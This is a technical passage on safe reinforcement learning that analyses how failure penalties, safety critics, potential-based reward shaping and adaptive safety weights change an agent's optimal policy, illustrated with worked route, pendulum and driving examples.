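SMBPO and SORL both build on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. A number called the temperature, $\alpha$, sets the size of this bonus. SAC's optimal policy gives every action a probability above zero, so no finite penalty can make it completely safe. If a state has one safe and one unsafe action whose values differ by $g$, the probability of the unsafe action is

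$$\frac{1}{1+e^{g/\alpha}}.$$

Keeping this probability below 0.1% requires a gap of at least $6.9\alpha$. Doubling the temperature therefore doubles the necessary gap. SMBPO adjusts the temperature during training, so a penalty that is large enough at one stage may be too small at another.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) proves that a large enough penalty can make the probability of unsafe actions as small as desired. Once the penalty exceeds some finite value, the policy's most likely action is safe in every state where safety is still possible. A designer can therefore train a stochastic policy and then use only its most likely actions. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics.

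Randomness during training can also make that final policy more robust. Massiani and colleagues rewarded a simulated pendulum for leaning towards 40 degrees, where its motor could no longer hold it, and gave it a penalty of 90 for falling past 90 degrees. Agents trained with more randomness, set by a higher temperature, kept the pendulum closer to upright, and their most likely actions withstood stronger disturbances. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot and a penalty of 500, higher temperatures also improved robustness but slowed its gait. In some cases the robot stood still and collected the reward for staying upright.

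### The safety condition in SORL

Honari and colleagues derive a condition under which SORL values every safe action above every unsafe one. They use the same worst-case comparison as in SMBPO, but in SORL both sides of the comparison depend on the safety weight $\lambda$.

On the safe side, SORL multiplies a negative reward by $\lambda Q$, where $Q$ is the critic's output. The current policy might choose a violation right after a safe action, so $Q$ could be as high as $\gamma_c$. The worst safe return is therefore

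$$\frac{\lambda\gamma_c r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}.$$

On the unsafe side, suppose the violation comes after $n$ steps. The critic's output at step $t$ must be at least $\gamma_c^{H-t}$, because at most $H-t$ steps remain. This limits the return to

$$R(n)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left(1-\lambda\gamma_c^{H-t}\right)r_{\max}-\frac{C\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

The margin $\Delta$ is the worst safe return minus the highest value of $R(n)$ for $n$ from 1 to $H$. The condition is $\Delta>0$.

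As an example, take $\gamma=0.99$, $\gamma_c=0.8$, $H=10$, $C=2$ and rewards between −1 and 1. The worst safe return is $-80\lambda$. For $\lambda$ below about 3.4, the best unsafe run delays the violation for all ten steps and has a return of $-171.3-3.4\lambda$. The margin is therefore

$$\Delta=171.3-76.6\lambda.$$

| Safety weight $\lambda$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin $\Delta$ | 171 | 95 | 18 | −59 |

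The condition holds only for $\lambda$ below about 2.2. With $C$ at its minimum of 1.21, the limit falls to about 1.3. The guarantee depends on the failure penalty, and increasing the critic's weight can only shrink the margin, because the proof allows for a critic that reports high risk even after safe actions. If the policy stays safe and the critic correctly outputs 0, the worst safe return is 0 and $\lambda$ has no upper limit.

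Honari and colleagues call $\Delta$ a measure of aggressiveness and choose $\lambda$ to match a target value of it. They write that a value closer to zero gives task performance more priority over a low failure rate. In the example, though, a smaller positive $\Delta$ means a larger $\lambda$, which takes more reward away from risky steps and can make the agent more cautious. $\Delta$ is better understood as the spare margin in the worst-case comparison. The value that worked best in their experiments differed between tasks.

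The proof also has a gap when $\lambda\gamma_c$ exceeds 1. The factor on a positive reward can then become negative. When it does, a task reward of 0 is better for the agent than $r_{\max}$. The formula for $R(n)$ doesn't account for this. Correcting the formula lowers the limit in the example only from 2.24 to 2.22.

A more serious problem is that the proof assumes a penalty of $C$ at every step after a violation, while the printed algorithm gives $-C$ once and ends the episode. With a single penalty of 2, the best unsafe return at $\lambda=0$ is about 7.8, while the worst safe return is 0. Raising $\lambda$ widens this gap, so no value of $\lambda$ satisfies the condition. A single penalty would have to be 200 to match the proof, unless the code includes the later penalties when it computes the value of the final state.

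### Small random risks

The bounds so far assume that unsafe actions are certain to lead to failure. When failure is only possible, the expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the probability of failure. In the route example, the shortcut earns 4 points more than the detour. If the shortcut causes a violation with probability $q$, the agent switches to the detour when the penalty exceeds $4/q$.

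| Risk on the shortcut | Penalty needed | Standard deviation of the penalty per trip | Trips to estimate the mean penalty to within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 12 | 144 |
| 1% | 400 | 40 | 1,584 |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 126 | 15,984 |

The last column gives the number of trips needed to reduce the standard error to 1 point. The average penalty at the threshold is 4 points in every row, but as the penalty per violation grows, that average comes from rarer violations. This is one source of the training noise that *CSPO* attributes to large penalty weights. An agent may see no violations in hundreds of trips on the riskiest row it can still tolerate.

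No penalty is large enough for every possible risk. With a penalty of 4,000, the agent avoids the shortcut at a risk of 0.2% but takes it at 0.05%. By choosing a penalty $K$, the designer in effect tolerates a risk of up to $4/K$ for this difference in reward. If the shortcut saved twice as much, the agent would accept twice the risk under the same penalty.

Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments that has the same limitation. They call an action safe if the best later policy keeps the chance of a violation below a threshold $p$. Any other action must cause a violation within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. One of their conditions on the penalty is

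$$C>\frac{r_{\max}(1-q\gamma^H)-(1-p)r_{\min}}{q\gamma^H-p}.$$

This derivation works only if $q\gamma^H>p$. Yet Thomas and colleagues also state that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, which would leave no valid penalty. Their statement holds if some action has a risk of exactly $p$. A finite penalty is possible if a clear gap separates tolerated from forbidden risks. Suppose every action's risk within ten steps is either below 1% or at least 20%. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, $C$ must be about 10.6, equivalent to a single penalty of 1,060. If the forbidden risks start at 2%, $C$ rises to about 244 and the single penalty to 24,400.

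Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate a penalty that minimises the chance of failure in random tasks that eventually end. Their formula for the reward on failure is

$$\min\left\{r_{\min},\;(r_{\min}-r_{\max})\frac{D}{\kappa}\right\}.$$

Here $D$ is the longest expected time until a task ends, and $\kappa$ is the smallest difference between any two policies in their chances of finishing safely, which measures how much the agent's choices affect safety. The paper proves that any reward on failure below this threshold makes every optimal policy minimise the chance of failure.

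In the route example, $D$ is 1, rewards lie between 6 and 10, and $\kappa$ equals the risk on the shortcut. The formula gives −40 at a risk of 10% and −400 at 1%. These values are a little stricter than necessary because the penalty replaces the 10 points for the trip instead of being added to them. At 10% risk, any value below −30 is enough. In larger tasks, two policies may differ only in details that do not affect safety, so the difference in their safety is 0 and the formula gives no finite value.

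Measuring $D$ and $\kappa$ is impractical in large tasks, so the algorithm in *ROSARL* sets the penalty to the lowest value estimate seen so far minus the highest. This formula omits $\kappa$, although the penalty can still grow as accidents lower the agent's value estimates. In a grid where the agent had to walk around lava, penalties that were too small led to unsafe policies, while larger ones slowed learning. When random actions replaced the agent's choices more often, the algorithm learned a larger penalty, but failures still became more common. In a harder robot navigation task, the algorithm failed far less often than standard constrained methods but earned less task reward.

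### What a penalty tolerates when no option is risk-free

If every useful action has some risk, a very large penalty can stop the agent from doing the task. Suppose the detour in the route example also has a 0.01% chance of a violation, and the robot can stay parked for a reward of 0. The detour is better than parking only while the penalty is below 60,000. But if the shortcut's risk is just 0.001 percentage points higher than the detour's, making the robot reject the shortcut takes a penalty above 400,000, and at that level the robot stays parked. Massiani and colleagues also expect penalties to harm task performance when no policy can guarantee safety, and they suggest a limit on risk instead.

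*The Weakest Link* (2026), which trains language models to reason under a worst-case cost limit, states that a penalty that grows without bound enforces the limit with certainty only if at least one policy can meet it and still earn a finite return. Otherwise every policy receives an unlimited penalty. The paper suggests basing the limit on the costs of correct answers already produced by a model trained on examples. This approach suits text generation because a model can repeat an acceptable answer word for word, whereas a robot in random surroundings may repeat the same actions and still have an accident.

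A designer can also calculate the accident rate that a penalty permits. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) does this by finding the crash rate at which driving is worth as much as leaving the car parked. Suppose a successful trip earns 10, a crash loses 100 and a parked car earns 0. Driving is worthwhile as long as the car completes more than ten trips for every crash. If trips are 10 kilometres long and crashes happen halfway, the break-even rate is one crash every 105 kilometres. To move it to one crash every million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a million.

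The paper applied this test to nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven of them scored a trip that ends in a crash halfway higher than staying parked. Even the strictest allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes as the paper's estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.

These penalties may be low partly because that makes training easier. With a realistic penalty, an unskilled agent can correctly learn that it drives too badly to leave its parking spot, and then it never improves. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* recommends starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

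## Checking what the shaped reward changes about the best policy

Shaping can leave the best policy unchanged, move it to the solution of the constrained problem, or produce a policy that solves neither the original problem nor the constrained one. In the route example, the best policy for the original problem always takes the shortcut, the best policy for the constrained problem takes it half the time, and an agent with too large a penalty never takes it. The shaped return can rise during training in all three cases, so one cannot tell from a learning curve which has occurred.

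| Change to the reward | Best policy under the shaped reward |
|---|---|
| Add the step-to-step change in some function of the state | The original optimum, whatever the budget |
| Subtract a large enough penalty for failure, with a budget of zero, no randomness and a safe option always available | The constrained optimum |
| Subtract a fixed multiple of the cost, with a budget above zero | If the constrained optimum has to be random, it can at best tie with other policies |
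| Subtract a forecast at every step, or scale the reward by predicted risk | Possibly neither, depending on timing and on the signs of the rewards |

### Shaping that preserves the original optimum

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a well-known failure of reward shaping. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The slides simplify this to a short path where each move loses the agent 1 point and each move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. Moving forward and then back gains 1 point in total, so the agent can collect points for ever without reaching the goal.

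Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that rules this out. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and adds its discounted change to the reward:

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Without discounting, a potential that rises by 3 with each position on the short path adds 3 points for a move forward and subtracts 3 for a move back. These cancel over the round trip, which loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. Course slides from Brown University (2024) give the same intuition, that without discounting the added rewards should sum to zero around any loop.

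The proof adds up the shaping terms along a run of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the run never ends and $\Phi$ is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero because $\gamma<1$. If the run ends and every final state has potential 0, the last term is zero. In both cases, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

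The same sum, started from any state and action, gives

$$\tilde Q^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-\Phi(s).$$

The values of all actions in a state shift equally, so the best action stays the best. Klassen notes that this equal shift holds for every policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which Bahrpeyma (2026) restates in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. If the designer assumes nothing about the environment or the task reward, only potential-based terms are sure to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. Other terms may preserve them in a particular task, but the designer has to check that they do.

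### A safety critic as a potential

Let $V_c(s)$ be a critic that predicts cost from the state alone, and set $\Phi(s)=-\lambda V_c(s)$. The agent now loses points when the predicted cost rises and gains points when it falls. Suppose the route example has two steps and no discounting. The agent chooses a route at the first step, and any violation happens at the second. The current policy takes each route half the time, so the critic outputs 0.05 at the start, 0.1 on the shortcut and 0 on the detour. With $\lambda=40$, the potentials are −2, −4 and 0.

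| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping when the agent chooses the route | −2 | +2 |
| Shaping when the agent reaches the end | +4 | 0 |
| Total shaping | +2 | +2 |
| Task reward plus shaping | 12 | 8 |

The agent loses points as soon as it takes the shortcut but gets them back at the end, so the shortcut is still 4 points better for any $\lambda$. A critic used this way cannot make an agent safe unless another part of the reward already does.

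It can, however, deliver a real penalty earlier. Adding both the plain penalty and the potential term gives

$$\tilde r=r-\lambda\big(c+\gamma V_c(s')-V_c(s)\big).$$

The bracket measures how much worse the safety forecast became at this step. This reward has the same best policies as $r-\lambda c$, because the two differ only by a potential term. But in the braking example, the penalty now arrives when the driver picks up too much speed, up to fourteen steps before the collision. Each violation still counts only once because the forecasts cancel.

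Three details can break the guarantee, one of which is the potential of the final state. Several critics output 1 in a state where a violation occurs, which would give that state a potential of −40. If the training code doesn't reset this to zero, the potential acts as an ordinary penalty of 40 per violation. The shortcut's average shaping in the table then drops from +2 to −2, and both routes score 8. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes zero potential at final states as the only requirement on the potential in tasks with finite episodes.

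The shaping term also has to use the same discount factor as the task reward, because otherwise the potentials from successive steps do not cancel. The critic may still have its own discount factor $\gamma_c$, since any function of the state can serve as a potential.

The last is the critic's input, since many safety critics take the action as well as the state. If $\Phi(s,a)=-\lambda Q_c(s,a)$, the term left over from the sum is $+\lambda Q_c(s,a)$, which is larger for more dangerous actions. If the shortcut earned only 5, it would be worse than the detour in both reward and risk, but at $\lambda=40$ it would score $5+4=9$ against the detour's 6, and the agent would take it. Averaging $Q_c$ over the policy's actions gives a state-only critic and avoids the problem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a less obvious failure in extending the method, in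 which one paper proposed a way to convert any added reward into potential form and a later paper showed that the conversion can alter the optimal policy.

A critic also changes during training. The guarantee survives if the shaping term uses the old version of the potential for the state the agent leaves and the new version for the state it reaches:

$$F_k=\gamma\,\Phi_{k+1}(s')-\Phi_k(s).$$

The next step then subtracts the same number this step added. Bahrpeyma warns that replay buffers and target networks separate when the agent collects a step from when it learns from it, so practical code may break this rule.

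Preserving the best policy does not ensure faster learning. According to Klassen, an ideal potential would be the value function of the best policy, since all remaining values would then be zero. For a penalised reward, that function is $V_r-\lambda V_c$ under the best policy, and a cost critic supplies at most the second term. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) uses the agent's own value estimate, multiplied by a constant $\eta$, as the potential. It proves convergence for $\eta$ between −1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1+\gamma)$, an upper limit of about 0.005 at $\gamma=0.99$. In tests on 40 Atari games, however, an $\eta$ near 2, far outside that range, worked best overall. By contrast, in *RECREG* (2026), which trains a separate policy to keep an agent safe, potential-based shaping of that policy's cost made learning slightly unstable and led to a suboptimal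 result. In another test, learning collapsed to the safest possible policy, with no task reward.

### Penalties that are meant to change the best policy

A designer who wants more caution than the task reward produces has to use a term that does not cancel. Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, shows the effect of such a term on a simulated robot arm that reaches past two pillars. The arm does not observe the pillars, but they stay near the same place, so it can learn to go around them. One reward penalises only collisions, while the other also penalises every step the arm spends within 8 centimetres of a pillar's surface. Despite the name "potential field", this proximity penalty depends on the current state, not on a change between states.

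A collision penalty is the same at every distance outside the pillar, and each step carries a small penalty, so the arm does best by passing as close as it can. Its minimum clearance averaged 9.6 millimetres, compared with 47.9 millimetres with the closeness penalty, which also made the path about 19% longer. Hao then widened the pillars from 3 to 5.5 centimetres in radius without retraining. The arm still reached the goal without a collision in 89% of trials with the closeness penalty, but in under 10% without it. Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 or 10 gave a comparable result in only one or two of ten training runs.

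If Hao had based the penalty only on the change in closeness from step to step, the agent would have lost points approaching the pillar and regained them moving away, so the best path would again have passed close to it. The closeness penalty uses the pillars' true positions during training, so the experiment does not test a learned critic, whose errors would change the margin around the pillars.

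### Why no fixed weight selects the half-and-half policy

A positive budget is harder to handle than a budget of zero, because the best policy may have to take a risk some of the time. In the route example, a policy that takes the shortcut with probability $p$ has an expected penalised reward of

$$6+4p-0.1\lambda p=6+(4-0.1\lambda)\,p.$$

This is a straight line in $p$, so its maximum lies at one end unless the line is flat.

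| Safety weight | Always the detour | Half and half | Always the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 6 | 6.05 | 6.10 |
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 41 | 6 | 5.95 | 5.90 |

Below a weight of 40, the agent should always take the shortcut, and above 40 it should never take it. At exactly 40, every mixture of the two routes has the same score, so the required policy is among the best ones, but the reward doesn't favor it over mixtures that break the budget. Near 40, the agent also can't easily tell which route scores higher. At a weight of 39, the routes differ by 0.1 points, while the penalty has a standard deviation of about 12 points per trip. Reducing the standard error of the average penalty to 0.1 takes about 14,000 trips on the shortcut.

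Multiplicative shaping has the same limitation here. SCPO's scaled reward is also linear in $p$, and the agent switches completely from one route to the other at $k\approx4.85$.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports an abrupt change of this kind in a task with lava to avoid. The penalty weights tested ranged from 0 to 1, and even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, reduced visits to the lava almost to the minimum. Part of this change probably comes from the algorithm, which scores each run relative to others in its group. The agent reached the goal more often when reward and penalty were combined after that comparison instead of before it.

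An algorithm that rewards randomness, such as SAC, does have a unique best policy for each weight. With a temperature of $\alpha$, it takes the shortcut with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(4-0.1\lambda)/\alpha}}.$$

If the budget were 0.03, the best share of shortcuts would be 30%. A weight of about 48.5 would produce that share at temperature $\alpha=1$, but the right weight at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 40.8, so the weight has to change with the temperature. In larger tasks, the bonus also rewards the agent for random choices unrelated to safety, and the result generally falls short of the constrained optimum.

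### Zero duality gap

These ties seem to conflict with a theorem that links the constrained problem to weighted rewards. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out the usual approach. For each weight, find the best value of the reward minus the weighted excess cost, then choose the weight that makes this value smallest. In the route example, the value is

$$D(\lambda)=\max_{0\le p\le1}\big[6+4p-\lambda(0.1p-0.05)\big].$$

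| Safety weight | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D(\lambda)$ | 10 | 9 | 8 | 9 |

Each entry is an upper limit on the reward of any policy within the budget, because such a policy has no excess cost and so receives no penalty. The lowest limit is 8, which equals the reward of the half-and-half policy. The difference between the lowest limit and the best feasible reward is called the duality gap, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it is zero for a general class of policies. The theorem gives the correct reward and weight, but it does not guarantee that a policy optimal at that weight stays within the budget. According to the paper, the result also does not make the problem solvable in every case.

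A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy improves one goal without worsening another. The half-and-half policy is Pareto optimal. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) show that, if the achievable returns form a polytope (a flat-sided convex shape), every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some positive weights on the goals. For the half-and-half policy in the route example, those weights correspond to $\lambda=40$, where all the policies tie for best.

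The gap can also be above zero. If the agent is not allowed to randomise, the best reward within the budget is 6 while the lowest limit is still 8, so the gap is 2. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives another example of a gap above zero, in which the agent has to meet its constraint under several possible models of the environment.

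When the environment is known, a planner can resolve the tie. The method in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) finds the best weight, keeps every policy that ties at that weight, and computes the mixture that solves the constrained problem. In the route example, it would keep both routes and take the shortcut half the time. An ordinary learning algorithm returns only one of the tied policies, so it loses the information needed to mix them.

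### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two constraints. An agent moves between a base and two regions it has to monitor. From the base, it can go to either region, and from a region, it can stay or return to the base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the remaining time as possible at the base.

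The solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability everywhere, which puts the agent in each of the three places a third of the time. A weighted reward gives 1 point per step at the base, $\lambda_1$ in region 1 and $\lambda_2$ in region 2. (It also subtracts a constant, which does not affect the choice.)

| Weights | Best behaviour | Requirements met? |
|---|---|---|
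| Both below 1 | At the base every second step | No, only half the time is left for two regions that need two thirds |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Always in region 1 | No, never in region 2 |
| $\lambda_2$ above 1 and above $\lambda_1$ | Always in region 2 | No, never in region 1 |
| Both exactly 1 | Every policy ties | By some policies |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues omit the case where the weights are equal and above 1. An agent with those weights stays permanently in whichever region it enters, so it never returns to the base. The only weights that allow the right policy also allow every other policy, so finding the right one is as hard as the original problem.

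The duality gap is still zero. With both weights at 1, every policy scores 1 point per step minus a third of a point for each of the two requirements, for a total of one third. The largest share of time the agent can spend at the base is also one third.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such ties are common. For any fixed weight, some deterministic policy is optimal. So when only a random policy can solve the constrained problem, at least one deterministic policy that does not solve it is also optimal at the same weight.

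### Adding the weight or the cost to the state

Their remedy is to make the safety weight part of the agent's state. During training, the algorithm draws states and weights at random and rewards the agent according to the weight it has drawn. The agent learns a whole family of policies, such as "shortcut" for weights below 40 and "detour" above. After training, the weight changes while the agent works. Written for a cost budget, the rule is

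$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\bar c_k-d)\big),$$

where $\bar c_k$ is the average cost per episode in period $k$ and $\eta$ is the step size. On the shortcut, the average cost exceeds the budget by 0.05 and the weight rises. On the detour, it is 0.05 below the budget and the weight falls. The agent ends up switching back and forth across 40, takes each route about half the time and earns 8 on average. The weight acts as a memory of how far past behaviour has gone over the budget.

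Under certain conditions, including that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average satisfies the constraints with probability 1. The average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible, where $B$ is the largest distance between a single cost and its limit. For the routes, $B=0.95$. At $\eta=1$ the loss is at most 0.45 points, but a weight that starts at 0 takes about 800 periods to reach 40, and the agent takes the shortcut throughout. At $\eta=20$ the weight takes only about 40 periods to reach 40, but the bound on the loss rises to 9 points, which is uninformative because the best reward is only 8.

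In a larger test, an agent had to divide its time among four regions, with minimum shares of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps.

This guarantee covers the sequence of actions, not any single policy in it. If a designer stops the updates at a weight of 39.9 and deploys that agent, it will always take the shortcut. To keep the guarantee, the designer has to continue the updates after deployment or store many of the policies and draw one at random for each trip. The average is also of little use to someone who takes a single trip, because the risk of that trip is either 10% or 0, depending on the current weight.

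In SCPO, Mhamed and Gu add a different quantity to the state, the cost so far in the episode. In their earlier example, with two states, ten steps and a budget of 5, suppose an agent that does not know this cost picks the costly state with probability one half at every step. It incurs a cost of 5 on average but goes over the budget in about 38% of episodes. Knowing the cost so far reduces that share to zero.

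This addition raises the number of states from 2 to 20. In tasks where cost can grow without limit, Mhamed and Gu divide the cost by the budget and cap the ratio just above 1, because the agent should behave the same way no matter how far it has exceeded the budget.

Tracking the cost within an episode suits a limit on each episode's cost. The changing weight also works for the routes because it carries information from one trip to the next.

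### When the reward depends on the policy

So far each weight has defined one fixed reward. A reward built from a critic of the current policy changes with the agent's behaviour, because the critic's forecast does, as Zhang and Guo point out for SMPO. An agent can therefore avoid a place simply because it still behaves badly there.

Suppose an agent at the door of a room can earn 6 by going around it or 10 by crossing it. Inside, it can act carefully, with no risk of a violation, or carelessly, with a 50% chance of one. The shaped reward subtracts 20 times the critic's predicted probability of a violation, once at the door and again inside. Early in training the agent is careless inside 60% of the time, so the prediction at the door is 0.3 and entering reduces the reward by 6. Even if the agent then crossed carefully, it would score only 4, less than the 6 for going around.

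| How often the agent is careless inside | Forecast at the door | Score for entering and crossing carefully | Score for going around |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 4 | 6 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 6 | 6 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Never | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The agent goes around the room, so it gathers no more experience inside. It stays careless there, and the forecast stays at 0.3. An agent that had already learned to be careful would have a forecast of 0 and would enter. The shaped reward reinforces what each policy already does at the door, so the lower-scoring policy can persist even though the room is safe for a careful agent.

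Under a plain penalty of 20 per violation, a careful crossing scores 10 regardless of how the agent currently behaves, so the reward has a single optimum. Learning can still go wrong, since an agent that values the room by its own average result of $10-20\times0.3=4$ will also stay out. But an agent that values the room by its best known action will enter once it has found the careful one. With the forecast penalty, it won't enter until its policy has shifted toward the careful action and the critic's forecast reflects that change.

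Exploratory visits can end the deadlock, because each one gives the agent a chance to learn to act carefully. SMPO's looser budget at the start of training is a related safeguard. Zhang and Guo used it to keep the agent from settling in a safe region before it had explored enough. When they fixed the budget at its final value instead, the agent earned much less reward early in training in one navigation task, and lower and more variable reward in a harder one.

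Another solution is a critic that predicts harm under the best available behaviour. It replaces the average over the policy's next actions with the minimum:

$$Q_c^*(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma_c\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{a'}Q_c^*(s',a')\Big].$$

This critic outputs 0 at the door, because a careful crossing is possible, and inside it penalises only the careless action. Its target does not change with the policy, so the shaped reward is fixed. Massiani and colleagues use the corresponding definition for deterministic systems, in which a state is safe if at least one way of acting from there never leads to failure. They note that reachability analysis, a method from control theory, computes safety values of this kind without reference to the task.

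Such a critic's estimates leave out the risk that the agent will act carelessly, so it protects less during training. It is also harder to learn, because taking the minimum favors underestimates, and a single underestimate near the door can make the whole room look safe.

### Solving a small version of the task

Before training a large network, a designer can find most of these problems by writing a version of the task with a few dozen states and solving it exactly.

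1. Keep the features that cause trouble. Include a delay between mistake and violation, a dangerous step with no reward, a negative reward if the real task has one, and every way in which an episode can end.
2. Solve the constrained problem by linear programming. Note the best reward, its cost, and the states in which the best policy randomises. If there are any, no fixed weight will select that policy.
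3. Compute the critic exactly for some starting policy, build the shaped reward and solve for the best policy. If the critic follows the policy, recompute it and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Repeat step 3 from a careless policy and from a careful one, updating only the states each policy visits. In the room example, they end on different sides of the door.
5. Score every resulting policy on task reward and cost separately. Compare it with the original optimum and with the solution from step 2.
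6. Raise and lower the weight by 1%. A policy that jumps from one extreme to the other is close to a tie.
7. For a potential, add up the shaping terms along two routes from the same start to an end state, with discounting. The totals should be equal, including on a route that ends in a violation.
8. Double the task reward, add a constant to it, and move the violation ten steps later. If the best policy changes, the designer will have to set the weight again whenever the real task changes in that way.

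## Updating the weight and running the training loop

A safety weight that suits an untrained agent may be too high or too low a million steps later, because the agent's rewards, risks and critic have all changed. Many methods therefore measure the agent's cost during training and adjust the weight in response. The outcome also depends on the order of the updates and on which versions of the critic and weight are used to compute each shaped reward.

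### One loop for two kinds of learner

An off-policy learner, such as SAC, trains on data from all its past policies. With a safety critic and an adaptive weight, a typical loop has these steps:

1. Set $\lambda$ to 0, fill the replay buffer with steps from random actions, and train the safety critic on them.
2. Run the current policy for a while. Store each state, action, task reward, cost and next state, and whether the episode ended.
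3. If any episodes have finished, compute their average total cost and update $\lambda$.
4. Draw a random batch of steps from the buffer.
5. Update the safety critic on the stored costs.
6. Compute the shaped reward for each step in the batch from the stored task reward, the current critic and the current $\lambda$.
7. Update the value network on the shaped rewards, then update the policy to favour actions with higher values.
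8. Move the target networks slightly towards the current ones. Repeat from step 4 for a set number of updates, then return to step 2.

An on-policy learner such as PPO trains only on data from its latest policy. It collects a large batch in step 2, uses that batch in steps 4 to 7, and discards it before collecting more. Zhang and Guo's SMPO works this way.

Even an off-policy learner should update the weight using only the cost of new episodes. Markowitz and colleagues use the average cost from the last epoch of training, although their agent learns from much older data. Suppose the budget is 25, the episodes in the replay buffer have an average cost of 60, and the current policy's average is 20. An update based on the buffer would keep raising the weight even though the current policy is already within budget.

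According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), convergence proofs require the critics to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the weight slowest, with step sizes that shrink over time. Practical methods often keep the weight's step size constant.

### Raising and lowering the weight

Bista describes an adaptive weight as a learned price of violating the constraint, which rises while cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. In RADPO, Simsir and colleagues use a variant of the rule of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues that divides the excess cost by the budget:

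$$\lambda \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\left(\lambda+\eta\,\frac{\hat J_c-d}{d},\;0,\;\lambda_{\max}\right).$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the recent average of undiscounted cost per episode, $\eta$ is the step size, and the clip keeps the weight between 0 and a cap of 10. The weight starts at 0, and the budget is 25. In CarGoal1, a navigation task with a car-like robot, $\eta$ is 0.055. The table applies the rule to five made-up cost measurements.

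| Update | Measured cost | Excess relative to the budget | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 2.0 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 60 | 1.4 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.220 |
| 4 | 25 | 0 | 0.220 |
| 5 | 15 | −0.4 | 0.198 |

At the fourth update, the cost equals the budget, so the weight doesn't change. The rule can therefore keep the weight at whatever value between 0 and the cap the task requires.

Simsir and colleagues found the step size $\eta$ the hardest setting to carry over between tasks, and their values ranged from 0.002 to 0.12. At a constant cost of 75, the weight reaches its cap after 91 updates with $\eta=0.055$ and after 1,000 with $\eta=0.005$. The rule updates the weight only when an episode finishes. Swimmer episodes never end early, so the weight updates less often and needs a large step size, 0.10.

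If the weight never hits its cap, the measured cost over $N$ updates satisfies

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}\hat J_{c,j}\;\le\; d+\frac{d\,(\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_0)}{\eta N}.$$

Each update adds $\eta$ times the relative excess to the weight, and the weight cannot rise by more than $\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_0$ in total, so the excesses cannot keep accumulating. Training in CarGoal1 lasts 3 million steps, which is 3,000 episodes and at most 3,000 updates. The bound after 3,000 updates is 26.5. For the tasks with $\eta=0.005$, it is 41.7, well above the budget.

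This bound, like the guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, covers only an average over many policies, so costs that alternate between 0 and 50 satisfy it. It also uses costs from training, when the agent adds exploration noise to its actions. Simsir and colleagues report that costs without this noise can differ appreciably. If the weight reaches its cap while cost is still 50, the rule discards every further increase and the violations can continue indefinitely.

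A low average cost can hide episodes with high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that an agent with an adaptive weight had a mean cost of 13.7 per episode in a car navigation task, but one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of 83 or more.

### Overshoot, oscillation and PID control

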